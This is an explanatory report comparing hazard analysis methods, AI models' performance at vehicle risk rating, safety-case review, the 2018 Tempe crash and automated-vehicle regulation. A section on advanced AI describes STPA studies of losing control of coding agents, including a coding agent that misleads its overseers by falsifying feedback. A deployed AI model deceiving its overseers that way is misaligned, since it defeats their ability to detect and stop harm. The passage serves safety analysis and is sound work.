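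A mammogram requires the patient to hold still, which can be impossible for someone with little upper-body strength. Staff can't hold her during the X-ray because of the radiation. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) studies MammoBot, a prototype that supports the patient with two robotic arms. Because the arms have to touch her, MammoBot can't rely on avoiding contact, the usual way to keep people safe near a robot.

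They first drew the procedure step by step with radiographers, radiologists, roboticists and people with experience of limited mobility. They then analysed it with two methods, Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design (SHARD) and STPA. SHARD is an adaptation of HAZOP with five guide words: omission, commission, early, late and value. They used STPA only for unsafe actions by the radiographer and the patient.

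The SHARD analysis found many timing problems in steps where the robot and people had to coordinate. For example, the arms might start moving before the system had confirmed the patient's posture. The analysis also found wrong values, such as unsuitable thresholds or readings from badly calibrated sensors. Technical and configuration problems were most common at the start of the procedure, and problems with timing and the order of steps became more common later.

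Analysts using STPA found ways reasonable human behaviour could become dangerous. A radiographer might approve a movement too soon or trust the automation too much, while a patient might shift because she was uncomfortable or had misunderstood an instruction. These actions were concentrated in the steps where the robot determines the patient's posture and positions its arms. Separating the radiographer's actions from the patient's was useful because the remedies differ. The radiographer needs a clearer display, for instance, and the patient needs an easy way to interrupt the robot.

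The team changed all 19 of its original requirements and added eight new ones. They recorded which analysis led to each change:

| | SHARD only | STPA only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed requirements | 10 | 4 | 5 |
| New requirements | 3 | 3 | 2 |

One original requirement was that the robot respond to the radiographer within a second. The revised requirement allows the robot to act only after the system has confirmed that the patient is ready and her posture is valid, because a fast response to a premature command could hurt her. A new requirement, derived from STPA, is that the system show when an automated decision is still provisional.

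The team deliberately used SHARD for technical faults and STPA for people's actions, so these counts partly reflect how they divided the work and don't show that SHARD is the better method.

That division may also have missed a hazard. One revised requirement has the robot automatically make its arms less rigid if it detects that the patient is uncomfortable, which could be dangerous if she depends on the arms to stay upright and nobody is ready to support her. An STPA of the robot's own commands would examine that situation directly. Stefanakos and colleagues acknowledge that they analysed a model of the procedure and not a robot in clinical use, so they still have to test whether the new requirements work and whether the extra checks keep patients in an uncomfortable position for longer.

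### Advanced AI models and the organisations that run them

Researchers have also begun to apply STPA to advanced AI models, including the software agents that AI companies use to write their own code. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) drew a control structure in which a safety team oversees engineers, engineers direct a coding agent, and the agent changes the company's code. One unsafe control action was stopping the agent too late. Even a stop command that works perfectly prevents harm only if the company can detect a problem, decide what to do and stop the agent before it causes damage. Testing the model alone wouldn't reveal a slow approval process or a monitor that reviews the agent's work only after the agent has finished.

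Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, take a more general approach. They go through each part of a control loop and list characteristics of AI that could cause people to lose control there. Engineers can use the list as prompts when writing loss scenarios. The framework covers only a simple loop during operation and leaves out groups of AI agents and systems that modify their own training. They don't address alignment, the problem of making an AI system's goals match people's intentions, and they consider it an open question whether the framework would work for far more capable AI.

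The evidence for both approaches is limited. Carlucci and colleagues used public documents to describe a generic company, so they identified possible hazards without confirming that any company has them. They note that other analysts might draw a different control structure, and they didn't rank the hazards because they lacked data on likelihood and severity. The feedback in the control structure could also be false if an agent deliberately misled its overseers. Leveson and Thomas's handbook has an optional security step in which engineers consider how an adversary could falsify feedback, and a company could apply this step by treating the agent as the adversary.

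## How many hazards do these analyses find, and how many do they miss?

Nobody can say what percentage of a system's hazards an analysis finds, because nobody has a complete list of them. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) explains that researchers could compare an analysis with the hazards that come to light over a system's lifetime, but that such studies are hard to carry out. Most researchers instead apply different methods to the same system and compare the results.

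### Comparing methods on the same system

In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) randomly divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. Each group used STPA, fault trees and FMEA once, on a different system each time: a train door controller, anti-lock brakes and a system that warns pilots of nearby aircraft. Because of this rotation, no method was always used by the strongest group or on the easiest system. The students had two hours of training in each method and two hours to apply it. Each group then agreed on a list of safety requirements for the software.

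| Method | Share of all requirements listed | Types of requirement covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner calculated the "recall" in the first column by dividing each method's count by the total from all three methods. Recall normally means the share of everything there is to find. Their shares add up to 100 percent, so they apparently counted a requirement twice if two methods produced it. Three equally good methods would each have scored 33 percent, even if together they had missed almost nothing.

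The figures are still useful for comparing the methods. The students listed about 36 percent more requirements with STPA than with FMEA, and almost twice as many as with fault trees. STPA took them 22 minutes longer than FMEA, but they listed about 10 percent more requirements per hour with STPA.

Each average comes from only three lists, each written by a group of students with little experience of safety analysis. The count also gives a trivial requirement the same weight as one that could prevent a death. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner had predicted that STPA would do best, and in the same year they published an STPA-based approach with Nancy Leveson, who created STPA. They didn't tell the students their prediction, which removes one source of bias.

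The difference was much smaller when two experienced researchers analysed a car's forward collision avoidance system, which warns the driver and then brakes. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) reports that one researcher found 22 hazards with STPA. The other, who had 20 years of industry experience, found 21 with FMEA without seeing the STPA results. Thirteen hazards were on both lists, nine were only on the STPA list and eight were only on the FMEA list.

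Both lists included many software errors, which contradicts the claim that FMEA can't find them. Some of the hazards found only with STPA arose from interactions between components, but none of those found only with FMEA did.

Only one analyst used each method, so it is impossible to tell how much of the difference came from the methods and how much from the analysts. Two analysts who both used FMEA might also have agreed on only 13 hazards. Future studies should include several analysts per method to measure how much results vary between analysts using the same method.

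### Estimating what both analysts missed

The overlap between two lists gives a rough estimate of how many hazards are on neither. Biologists use the same calculation, called capture–recapture, to estimate the size of an animal population. In Sulaman and colleagues' study, the FMEA analyst found 13 of the 22 hazards on the STPA list, or 59 percent. If the FMEA analyst also found 59 percent of all the hazards, the total is

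N = (21 × 22) / 13 ≈ 36

The two lists contain 30 different hazards, so both analysts missed about six. Each of them alone missed about 40 percent.

This calculation, which Sulaman and colleagues didn't make, assumes that all hazards are equally easy to find and that the analysts found them independently. But both analysts will probably find the obvious hazards and miss the obscure ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Using two different methods can have the opposite effect, because analysts using different methods tend to look for different hazards. The estimate also depends on how finely each analysis divides the hazards, since Sulaman and colleagues matched some of the STPA hazards to two FMEA entries each.

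The estimate is still useful as a warning. Suppose two teams separately analyse the hospital robot's corridor and each list 20 hazards. If they share 16, the estimated total is 25, and the teams have found 24 of them. If they share only five, the estimated total is 80, and 45 hazards would be on neither list. In that case, the hospital should continue the analysis before it lets the robot run. Comparing the lists takes little effort once both exist, but the teams must not discuss their findings beforehand.

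### Autonomous carriers and a model ship

Researchers at VTT compared STPA with HAZOP on driverless carriers that move containers around a port, on roads shared with trucks, cyclists and pedestrians. *Hazard Analysis of an Autonomous Container Handling System* (Heikkilä, Malm and colleagues, 2023) reports that the three researchers using STPA and the two using HAZOP identified mostly similar scenarios in about the same time. Many scenarios involved late or out-of-order commands, which both methods prompt analysts to consider.

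Heikkilä and colleagues based their comparison on the participants' experience and gave no counts. The teams also exchanged some ideas while defining the system, which may have made their results more similar.

The main difference was that HAZOP teams tend to assume the intended behaviour is safe. They could therefore miss a hazard like the blocked fire doorway, where the hospital robot stops as its designers intended.

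Torkildson, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical studies of methods for safety and security co-analysis of autonomous boat*, compared three methods that cover both accidents and cyberattacks. They used ReVolt, a three-metre model of a ship that was still under remote control. Each method led them to different hazards:

- **FMVEA**, a version of FMEA that includes attacks, mostly revealed failures of single components, such as a lost connection.
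- **STPA with a security step** revealed more problems between components or people, such as planning a departure before the dock had given permission.
- **CHASSIS**, which applies HAZOP guide words to the ways people use a system, revealed problems with the order of operations, such as an operator giving commands before completing the safety procedures.

Torkildson and colleagues conclude that STPA and CHASSIS can reveal more hazards than FMVEA but may take longer. Their time records don't clearly support the claim about time. The recorded hours total 78 for FMVEA, 82 for STPA and 82.5 for CHASSIS. The FMVEA total includes 33 hours of rating risks and choosing remedies, but that analysis also concentrated on a single component, the onboard computer.

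The researchers acknowledge that their lists may be incomplete. They also argue that none of the three methods would be enough for a system that learns, which would also need continuous verification. This is reasonable, but the study couldn't test it because the boat didn't learn.

### Tests against known hazards

Researchers can also check whether an analysis reveals known hazards, but this is a fair test only if the analysts don't already know them. In *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016), an analyst applied HAZOP guide words to diagrams of how people would use a robot. The analyst found every hazard identified in an earlier workshop with robotics experts, but had taken part in that workshop, so the match isn't surprising. The analyst also found hazards that the workshop participants had missed, such as the robot getting in the way of medical staff during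 an emergency. These new hazards are better evidence for the method.

*Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC* (Thomas, 2021) describes blind exercises at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Staff received descriptions of real control systems from the nuclear industry and used STPA to look for flaws, working alone or in groups of two to eight. Nobody told them that each system had a flaw its designers and reviewers had overlooked. Every group found real flaws, and teams of about four or more produced the most consistent results.

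The exercises show that people new to STPA can find important flaws with it, at least when they can question an expert about the method. They don't show that STPA is better than other methods, because the organisers used systems with flaws that teams had already missed using traditional methods, and no second group tried HAZOP or FMEA on the same descriptions with the same help. Thomas, who co-wrote the STPA handbook with Leveson, doesn't report what share of the known flaws each group found.

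Leveson's *STPA Primer* describes a fairer test, run by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the electricity industry. Experts in several methods, including fault trees, HAZOP, FMEA and STPA, each analysed the same nuclear plant design without knowing that an accident had happened at a plant of that design. Only the STPA analysis included a scenario for the accident. This is good evidence that STPA can reveal something the other methods miss, but one accident isn't enough to tell how often that happens.

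Leveson also describes a blood gas analyser that US regulators had recalled. A team had spent a year on the original FMEA and listed 75 hazardous scenarios, but not the one that caused the recall. One person using STPA listed 175 scenarios in two weeks, and nine of them led to the behaviour that caused the recall. This comparison is weaker because Leveson does not say whether the person knew the reason for the recall.

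A longer list of hazards isn't always more useful. *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems* (Teikari, 2014) describes an STPA of a shutdown system at Canada's Darlington nuclear plant. The analyst found more hazards and causes than an earlier FMEA had, but none of them was particularly significant. Teikari also noted that little evidence about STPA had come from anyone but Leveson and her students. Leveson writes that STPA did better in every real-world comparison, but Sulaman's and Heikkilä's teams later found much smaller differences.

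A more convincing test would use perhaps 20 systems whose flaws were discovered only in service. Researchers would choose the systems regardless of which method had missed the flaws, then give the same system descriptions to several teams using each method. The result would still be imprecise. If teams using one method found 15 of the 20 flaws, the method's true success rate could be anywhere from about 51 to 91 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The test would also leave out hazards that hadn't yet caused trouble.

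### Can AI models do the analysis?

AI models can write a list of hazards in minutes, so engineers are tempted to use them for at least the first draft. In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on the hazard analysis and risk assessment that carmakers carry out under ISO 26262, using 1,000 of the 3,000 cases they had collected from industrial projects. In every case, the vehicle produces drive force or torque that it shouldn't. The cases vary in features such as the road, weather, speeds and nearby people.

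Certified safety engineers wrote the original analyses in workshops. Two engineers then reviewed each case and agreed about 90 percent of the time. A senior engineer settled their disagreements.

The models first had to describe the hazardous event, the hazard and the people at risk. Another AI model graded their answers against the engineers' text, and its grades agreed closely with those of certified engineers on a sample of 180 answers. Most models scored above 0.9 out of 1 for identifying the people at risk. None scored above 0.20 for the chain of events leading to harm, although their descriptions often sounded plausible.

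Wu and colleagues found that the models often left out details that affect the risk. In one case, the engineers described a car travelling downhill that hits a vehicle 33 metres ahead. The model described a car on a straight urban road that hits the vehicle ahead. The scenario printed in the paper gives the distance but doesn't mention a slope, so some of the low scores may reflect information that the models never received.

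### What a macro-F1 score of 0.261 means

The models also had to rate severity, exposure and controllability, and derive an integrity level from those ratings. The levels in these cases were QM (ordinary quality management), ASIL A, ASIL B and ASIL C. Wu and colleagues measured performance with the macro-F1 score because accuracy can be misleading when one level is much more common than the others.

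For each level, precision (P) is the share of the model's ratings at that level that are correct. Recall (R) is the share of the cases truly at that level that the model identifies. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The macro-F1 score is the average of the F1 scores for all the levels, with each level counting equally. A perfect model scores 1.

Suppose 70 of 100 cases are QM and 10 each are ASIL A, B and C. A model that rates everything QM is right 70 percent of the time but misses every serious hazard. Its F1 score is 0.82 for QM and zero for the other levels, so its macro-F1 is about 0.21.

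Wu and colleagues gave each model three worked examples. They then ran the test again with the same examples and asked the model to write out its reasoning before answering. These are the macro-F1 scores for the integrity level:

| Model | Examples only | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.261 | 0.122 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.260 | 0.183 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.259 | 0.202 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 0.238 | 0.155 |
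| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.217 | 0.178 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.208 | 0.187 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.178 | 0.247 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.164 | 0.182 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.135 | 0.113 |

For comparison, a short set of fixed rules scored 0.171, better than five of the 18 AI results. One rule gave the highest severity to any case involving a pedestrian or cyclist. The best models did better than the rules, but still not well enough to rate hazards unsupervised. The table covers only nine models, and newer ones may do better.

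Written reasoning lowered the score for seven of the nine models and made the models much more likely to dismiss serious hazards. They wrongly rated 41.0 percent of the ASIL A, B and C cases as QM with written reasoning, compared with 14.9 percent with examples only. For ASIL C, the most serious level in the test, the figure rose from 10.8 to 39.2 percent.

Accuracy alone could have hidden this problem, because written reasoning raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-122B from 24 to 53 percent, the best result in the test. QM is the most common rating, so a model can improve its accuracy by choosing QM more often, even if it dismisses more of the serious hazards.

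The models also rated some hazards too high. In one case, a car was slowing down from 40 km/h as a pedestrian or cyclist crossed 33 metres ahead. The engineers judged that the driver could probably avoid a collision and rated the case C1 for controllability, which led to ASIL B. The model rated it C3, which led to ASIL D. The engineers' rating is plausible, because a driver who reacts in one second and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared stops from 40 km/h in about 20 metres, although unwanted drive force would lengthen this distance.

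The models did worst at rating controllability, with a best macro-F1 score of 0.216. This might matter less for driverless cars, since engineers would often rate the controllability of their hazards C3 anyway. But the models also struggled to rate exposure. SAFARI also covers only one malfunction, so its results may not apply to errors in perception or planning.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the models are better suited to exploring hazards and drafting documents than to rating risk by themselves. A cautious team could write its own list of hazards first and then ask a model for additions. The engineers would review each suggestion, and the model could not remove a hazard or lower its rating. The team would spend some time rejecting false suggestions, but it would be no worse off if the model missed a hazard, provided nobody assumed the list was complete because the model added nothing.

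### An AI tool that analyses itself

An AI tool can also make mistakes that a rating test doesn't measure, such as citing a safety standard that doesn't exist. In *Who Analyses the Analyser*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) built a tool that uses language models to carry out an STPA, then applied STPA to the tool itself. The hazards they identified included releasing a report with unresolved errors and letting a tampered system description influence the analysis.

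The results led to eight rules for running the tool, such as keeping a record of every call to a model. Another 21 rules govern the analysis the tool writes. For example, the model must not invent facts, and every safety constraint must be measurable.

The tool's software also limits how much the model can leave out. It creates a blank entry for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe control action. The model must fill in each entry or explain why it doesn't apply. Automatic checks then look for problems such as vague wording and unverified standards. If the checks find an error, the tool won't produce a PDF or send an email unless an engineer gives a written reason for overriding the block.

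The blank entries prevent the model from skipping any of the four types, but only for the controllers and commands it has identified. If the model leaves the fire alarm panel out of the hospital's control structure, the tool creates no entries for the panel's commands. The analysis could then omit the blocked fire doorway and still look complete.

Tetteh and colleagues tested whether the tool could rediscover its own rules from a description of its design. With two stronger models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4, it recovered 18 of the 21 rules for the analysis and all eight rules for running the tool. With a weaker pair, it recovered 12 of the analysis rules and three of the rules for running the tool. The researchers counted a rule as recovered if the text matched certain word patterns, so a match doesn't prove that the model understood the rule or would follow it.

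In a separate test with 20 prompts designed to provoke unsafe answers, adding the 21 rules raised the average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85. General instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest made no difference. Tetteh and colleagues also report that a stronger set of rules seemed to produce full coverage in an earlier test, but the improvement disappeared when they repeated the test under controlled conditions. Teams using such a tool should therefore run it more than once before relying on its output.

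With models from five vendors, the tool listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. Some of this range may come from differences between the systems, and a longer list may divide the same problem into more entries. The tool can match similarly worded entries across lists from different models, which helps engineers find entries that only one model produced.

Agreement between models is weaker evidence that a list is complete, because models that share errors, as Kim and colleagues found, may also overlook the same hazards. The capture–recapture estimate of the total would then be too low, as it is when two people notice only the obvious hazards. Before using such a tool on a new robot, a team could try it on an older system with a known flaw, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did with its staff. The flaw would have to be one that nobody had described publicly, because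 the description might otherwise be in the model's training data.

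## What does a design review examine when behaviour is learned?

A trained component's behaviour depends on parameters that come from training and may number in the millions, while its code mostly specifies which numbers to multiply. If developers train two copies of a person detector on different images, the copies will behave differently even though their code is identical. Reviewers should still read the drawings and the code, because they can find a badly placed camera or a missing time limit, but they can't learn from either whether the robot will stop for someone in a wheelchair.

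Reviewers therefore examine the reasons for believing that the system will behave safely. One way to do this is to follow a single hazard, such as hitting a wheelchair user, through all the project's records:

- **Operating domain:** Does it list wheelchairs?
- **Hazard log:** Does it include a collision with one, and who is responsible for the entry?
- **Requirements:** What must the robot do when it meets a wheelchair?
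- **Architecture:** Which parts have to work for that to happen, and what happens if one doesn't?
- **Data records:** How many wheelchair users appear in the training images, and who labelled them?
- **Test evidence:** How did the finished model perform on wheelchair users it hadn't seen before?
- **Safety case:** Does the argument connect all these records, or does it skip a step?

A gap at any point is a finding, even if every document looks complete on its own.

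### Stages 3 to 6 of SACE as a series of reviews

Stages 3 to 6 of SACE can serve as four reviews. Hawkins and colleagues specify what engineers must check at each stage but set no formal rules for stopping a project, so the stop conditions below are this report's suggestions, based on those checks.

| Stage | Question for the reviewer | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 3. Safe operating concept | If the system met all these requirements, would it handle every hazardous scenario safely enough? | A hazardous scenario has no requirement, or nobody has defined "safely enough" |
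| 4. Safety requirements | If every part met its own requirements, would the whole system meet the original one? | A part can't do what the engineers need from it |
| 5. Design | Why did the designers choose this, and what did they give up? | A decision that affects safety has no recorded justification |
| 6. Hazardous failures | What could this design do that is dangerous, even if it meets its requirements? | A dangerous failure has no remedy, or the designers added a remedy without repeating the analysis |

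In Stage 3, engineers describe safe behaviour as someone could observe it from outside. For example, a driverless car must keep enough distance to react if the car in front brakes suddenly. This requirement doesn't mention the brakes, because the engineers haven't yet decided how to meet it. The reviewer should ask what "enough" means. If both cars are travelling at speed v, the smallest safe gap is roughly

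gap = v × t + v²/(2b) − v²/(2f)

where t is the driverless car's reaction time, b is its deceleration and f is the deceleration of the car in front. At 25 metres per second (90 km/h), with t = 0.5 seconds, b = 6 and f = 8 metres per second squared, the gap is about 26 metres. If worn tyres reduce b to 4, it doubles to about 52 metres. Hawkins and colleagues want engineers to validate such assumptions and record them in the safety case.

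One of SACE's examples might not pass this review, because it requires that an insulin pump's alarms not "unnecessarily distract or disturb" intensive care nurses but doesn't define which alarms are necessary.

The safe operating concept may also include a reduced operating domain for use after a failure. For instance, if a shuttle bus loses its long-range sensors, it might continue at low speed to a safe place using its short-range ones. The reviewer has to check that the lower speed is low enough for the remaining sensors.

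In Stage 4, engineers turn these requirements into requirements for individual components. Suppose the hospital robot must not hit anyone who walks towards it at up to 1 metre per second, even on a wet floor. If the robot travels at 0.8 metres per second, it has to detect the person about 3.1 metres away. If the chosen detector is reliable only up to 2.5 metres, the project should stop until someone changes the design. Slowing the robot to 0.5 metres per second would solve the problem, because it would then need to detect the person only 2 metres away.

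A requirement can also lose its original meaning when engineers translate it into requirements for individual components. "Detect the person" might become "draw a box that overlaps the labelled box by at least half". A detector could pass that test with a box that covers a person's chest but misses her outstretched foot, which is much closer to the robot.

In Stage 5, designers justify their main decisions, including any protection against unexpected situations and faults. Hawkins and colleagues describe several standard ways to tolerate software faults, and two of them are hard to apply to trained components. In a recovery block, a checker tests one version's output and switches to another version if the test fails. But a detector that misses a person reports an empty corridor, which is plausible enough that the checker may accept it. In N-version programming, several versions run together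 and a checker compares their answers. This doesn't require a test for wrong answers, but it works poorly if the versions make the same mistakes, as Nagao and Machida's object detectors often did.

Hawkins and colleagues suggest that a high-risk system may need an independent reviewer from another organisation, while a colleague with an independent view may be enough for a low-risk system.

In Stage 6, engineers might find that a shuttle's cameras misjudge the distance to the footpath in strong, low sunlight. Hawkins and colleagues suggest adding the guide word "erroneous but credible" to a HAZOP to cover information such as a map that still shows a door in its old position. If the engineers fix a problem by adding a sensor, they have to repeat the analysis, because the new sensor may interfere with an old one.

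### A safety argument that fails

Suppose the hospital robot's safety case includes this argument:

- **Claim:** The camera channel misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 people within 3.1 metres, including visitors.
- **Evidence:** The detector found the person in all 3,000 test images from the corridor.
- **Reasoning:** With no misses in 3,000 trials, the miss rate is below 1 in 1,000 at 95 percent confidence.

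The calculation is correct if the trials are independent. The reviewer learns from the data records that the images came from only 60 walks along the corridor, 50 from each. Images taken a fraction of a second apart are nearly identical, so a detector that finds a person in one will probably find them in the next. If each walk counts as one trial, the upper limit on the miss rate is about 1 in 20, by the same calculation as for the forest drone. The person's posture and the lighting change a little during each walk, so the images are equivalent to somewhere between 60 and 3,000 independent trials. The engineers don't know where in that range the number falls, so they can no longer support the claim.

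The reviewer also finds that everyone in the images was a porter in uniform. The test therefore provides almost no evidence about visitors, who may wear dark coats, carry flowers or push prams.

The reviewer has shown that the evidence doesn't support the claim, not that the detector is unsafe. The engineers need either many more separate encounters, with people who resemble the corridor's actual users, or a design that relies less on the camera. More images from the same walks wouldn't help. SACE's argument templates mark points where engineers must justify their confidence in a piece of evidence, and this test set would need that justification.

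### The 2018 crash in Tempe

The Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, was a modified Volvo with a test operator in the driver's seat. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. Her phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. The NTSB also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

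The design relied on the operator to deal with emergencies, so her distraction doesn't excuse it. This is part of what the car's software recorded:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and travelling in the next lane |
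| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane, so the car plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path, but the software suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | An alarm sounds and the car starts to slow down gradually |

Some accounts say that the software recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 1.2 seconds before impact, but according to the NTSB, it never did.

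A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that the prediction errors mattered more than the one-second delay in braking, which Uber's engineers had added because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 metres from the pedestrian. The software limited deceleration to 7 metres per second squared and also limited how quickly it could build up. If the car had braked immediately within those limits, it would still have hit her at about 56 km/h, compared with the actual 63 km/h. At 2.6 seconds before impact, it was about 50 metres away and could have stopped in about 42, but it didn't brake because the software predicted that she would stay out of its path.

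A design review could have caught several of the problems. SACE didn't exist in 2018, so the middle column of this table is a judgement made in hindsight.

| What the design didn't provide for | Stage at which a review should have caught it | What Uber changed |
|---|---|---|
| The software never assumed that a pedestrian might intend to cross away from a crosswalk | 3, because a foreseeable scenario had no adequate requirement | The software treats crossing there as a possible goal |
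| The software discarded an object's past positions when its classification changed | 6, with the guide word "intermittent" | The software keeps the positions |
| The car delayed emergency braking, and wouldn't brake hard merely to soften a crash | 5, as a decision that needed justification | The car brakes without the delay, even if it can't avoid the crash |
| Uber's system switched off Volvo's own emergency braking | 5, because nothing fully replaced it | Volvo's system stays on, and Uber's radars use a different frequency |
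| One operator did the work of two | 4, because the design required more attention than one person could reliably give | Two operators, with a camera that detects when the driver looks away |

Reviewers could have asked about the first and last rows without hindsight. Uber trained its operators to expect jaywalkers, and its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. The company also caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018, although it rarely checked the videos. Given these records, a safety argument that relied on an attentive operator would have been hard to defend.

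But nobody had the job of making that challenge. Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. It created a separate safety department after the crash.

Some evidence suggests the technical changes would have helped. In Uber's simulation, the revised software recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and stopped the car in time. Volvo simulated 20 variations of her movement, and its standard braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. Both companies were testing their own products, and Volvo assumed the sensors worked perfectly. Thatcham Research, a British research centre, later recreated the crash with a dummy on a closed course, and the standard Volvo either stopped in time or slowed significantly.

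When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it used a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh and a top speed of 25 mph, down from 45 mph in Tempe.

### Independent assessors and approval authorities

No outside body had reviewed Uber's design either. Arizona didn't require companies to apply before testing a car with someone inside. The NTSB recommended that the state require an application with a plan for managing risk, and have experts evaluate it before issuing a permit.

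Companies can also hire an independent assessor. UL 4600, a voluntary standard first published in 2020, lists what a safety case for an autonomous product should cover and calls for independent assessment. It doesn't set a minimum level of performance for the product. An assessor's finding that a company has argued its safety case properly therefore doesn't mean that its cars meet any particular accident rate.

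In the EU, manufacturers of fully automated vehicles need approval under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), the first EU approval scheme for such vehicles. It covers vehicles that operate in a predefined area or on a fixed route, and automated parking. The manufacturer submits a file describing the operating domain, the architecture, the response to failures, and how it chose its test scenarios. The manufacturer must also state that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risk. The approval authority, or a technical service working for it, then assesses the system.

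The regulation defines an unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk to occupants and other road users that is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable situations. Under this definition, overall risk could fall while risk to one group rises. For example, a robotaxi service that prevented ten deaths among passengers but caused five more among cyclists would have a lower overall risk. Hawkins and colleagues mention the alternative of judging a car scenario by scenario so that it distributes risk more fairly. An authority could ask for a breakdown by scenario when it examines the file.

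Britain is taking a similar approach. Its Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to issue a statement of safety principles, which is still in draft. The principles must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This standard resembles one of the three options that failed to win majority support in the Law Commission's consultation. Reviewers will still have to decide how to measure a careful and competent driver's performance.

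### The UN rules agreed in 2026

In June 2026, a UN vehicle standards forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The rules come in two sets because countries belong to different treaties. One is a Global Technical Regulation, which governments must put into effect through their own laws. The other is UN Regulation No. 185, for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals.

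Regulation 185 isn't in force yet. The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's members on 30 July, and they have six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027.

The rules focus on the manufacturer's argument that its vehicle is safe. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, notes that the Global Technical Regulation emphasises a safety case instead of prescribing one performance figure. *ADS* (2026), from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the forum, says manufacturers must also have a safety management system and test their vehicles in simulation, on tracks and on real roads. UNECE's meeting records, in *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), describe both sets of rules as relying more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring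 in use than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

This is reasonable for learned behaviour, since a manufacturer could train a system to pass a fixed list of tests. But it gives the assessor much more to judge. Two authorities could read the same safety case and reach different conclusions, and under Regulation 185, other countries would normally have to accept an approval from the more lenient one. UNECE's experts are writing guidance to make the assessments more consistent. A draft appears in *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

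A definition can determine what a manufacturer has to show. The experts considered a proposal to count animals as road users, but some asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects. They postponed the decision, although the draft already listed animal behaviour among the things a car may encounter.

### Does approval move the testing onto public roads?

In *A Laboratory on the Road*, Eriksson (2026) argues that the EU's approval process never resolves the risks of automated driving. Authorities can't fully inspect a system's behaviour or reproduce real traffic in a laboratory, so they restrict where the vehicle may operate, test its overall behaviour in selected scenarios, and rely on road tests and surveillance after it goes on sale. Eriksson concludes that this approach removes the boundary between testing and use, and makes members of the public subjects in an experiment that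 keeps being extended.

The UN regulation on automated driving systems states that the systems are too complex to be assessed by performance tests alone, and it requires manufacturers to report data from vehicles in use. The FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, supports the rules, but in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) it regards them as the beginning of an evolving framework and not as definitive validation of the technology.

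The case for allowing the vehicles anyway is that some risks are too rare to measure beforehand. Suppose human drivers have one fatal crash every 200 million kilometres. To show with 95 percent confidence that a driverless car does no worse, its maker would need about 600 million kilometres of driving without a fatal crash. Simulation can provide that distance, but it covers only the situations that someone thought to simulate.

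A staged release limits harm while evidence accumulates. The EU has capped registrations at 1,500 vehicles of each type per year. If 1,500 vehicles each travel 50,000 kilometres in a year, they cover 75 million kilometres. If they were five times as dangerous as a human driver, they would cause about two fatal crashes in that year, and a fleet of 150,000 of them would cause about 190.

The same cap makes the danger harder to detect. A type that dangerous would still have about a 15 percent chance of getting through the year without a fatal crash. A first year without one is therefore weak evidence of safety, so authorities also need to look at more frequent events, such as minor collisions.

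The EU is lifting the cap first for automated parking, a sensible place to start because the speeds are low. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) limits parking systems to 30 km/h and requires them to avoid all collisions with people or obstacles in their path. The tests include placing an object behind a bend and at several points on and near ramps.

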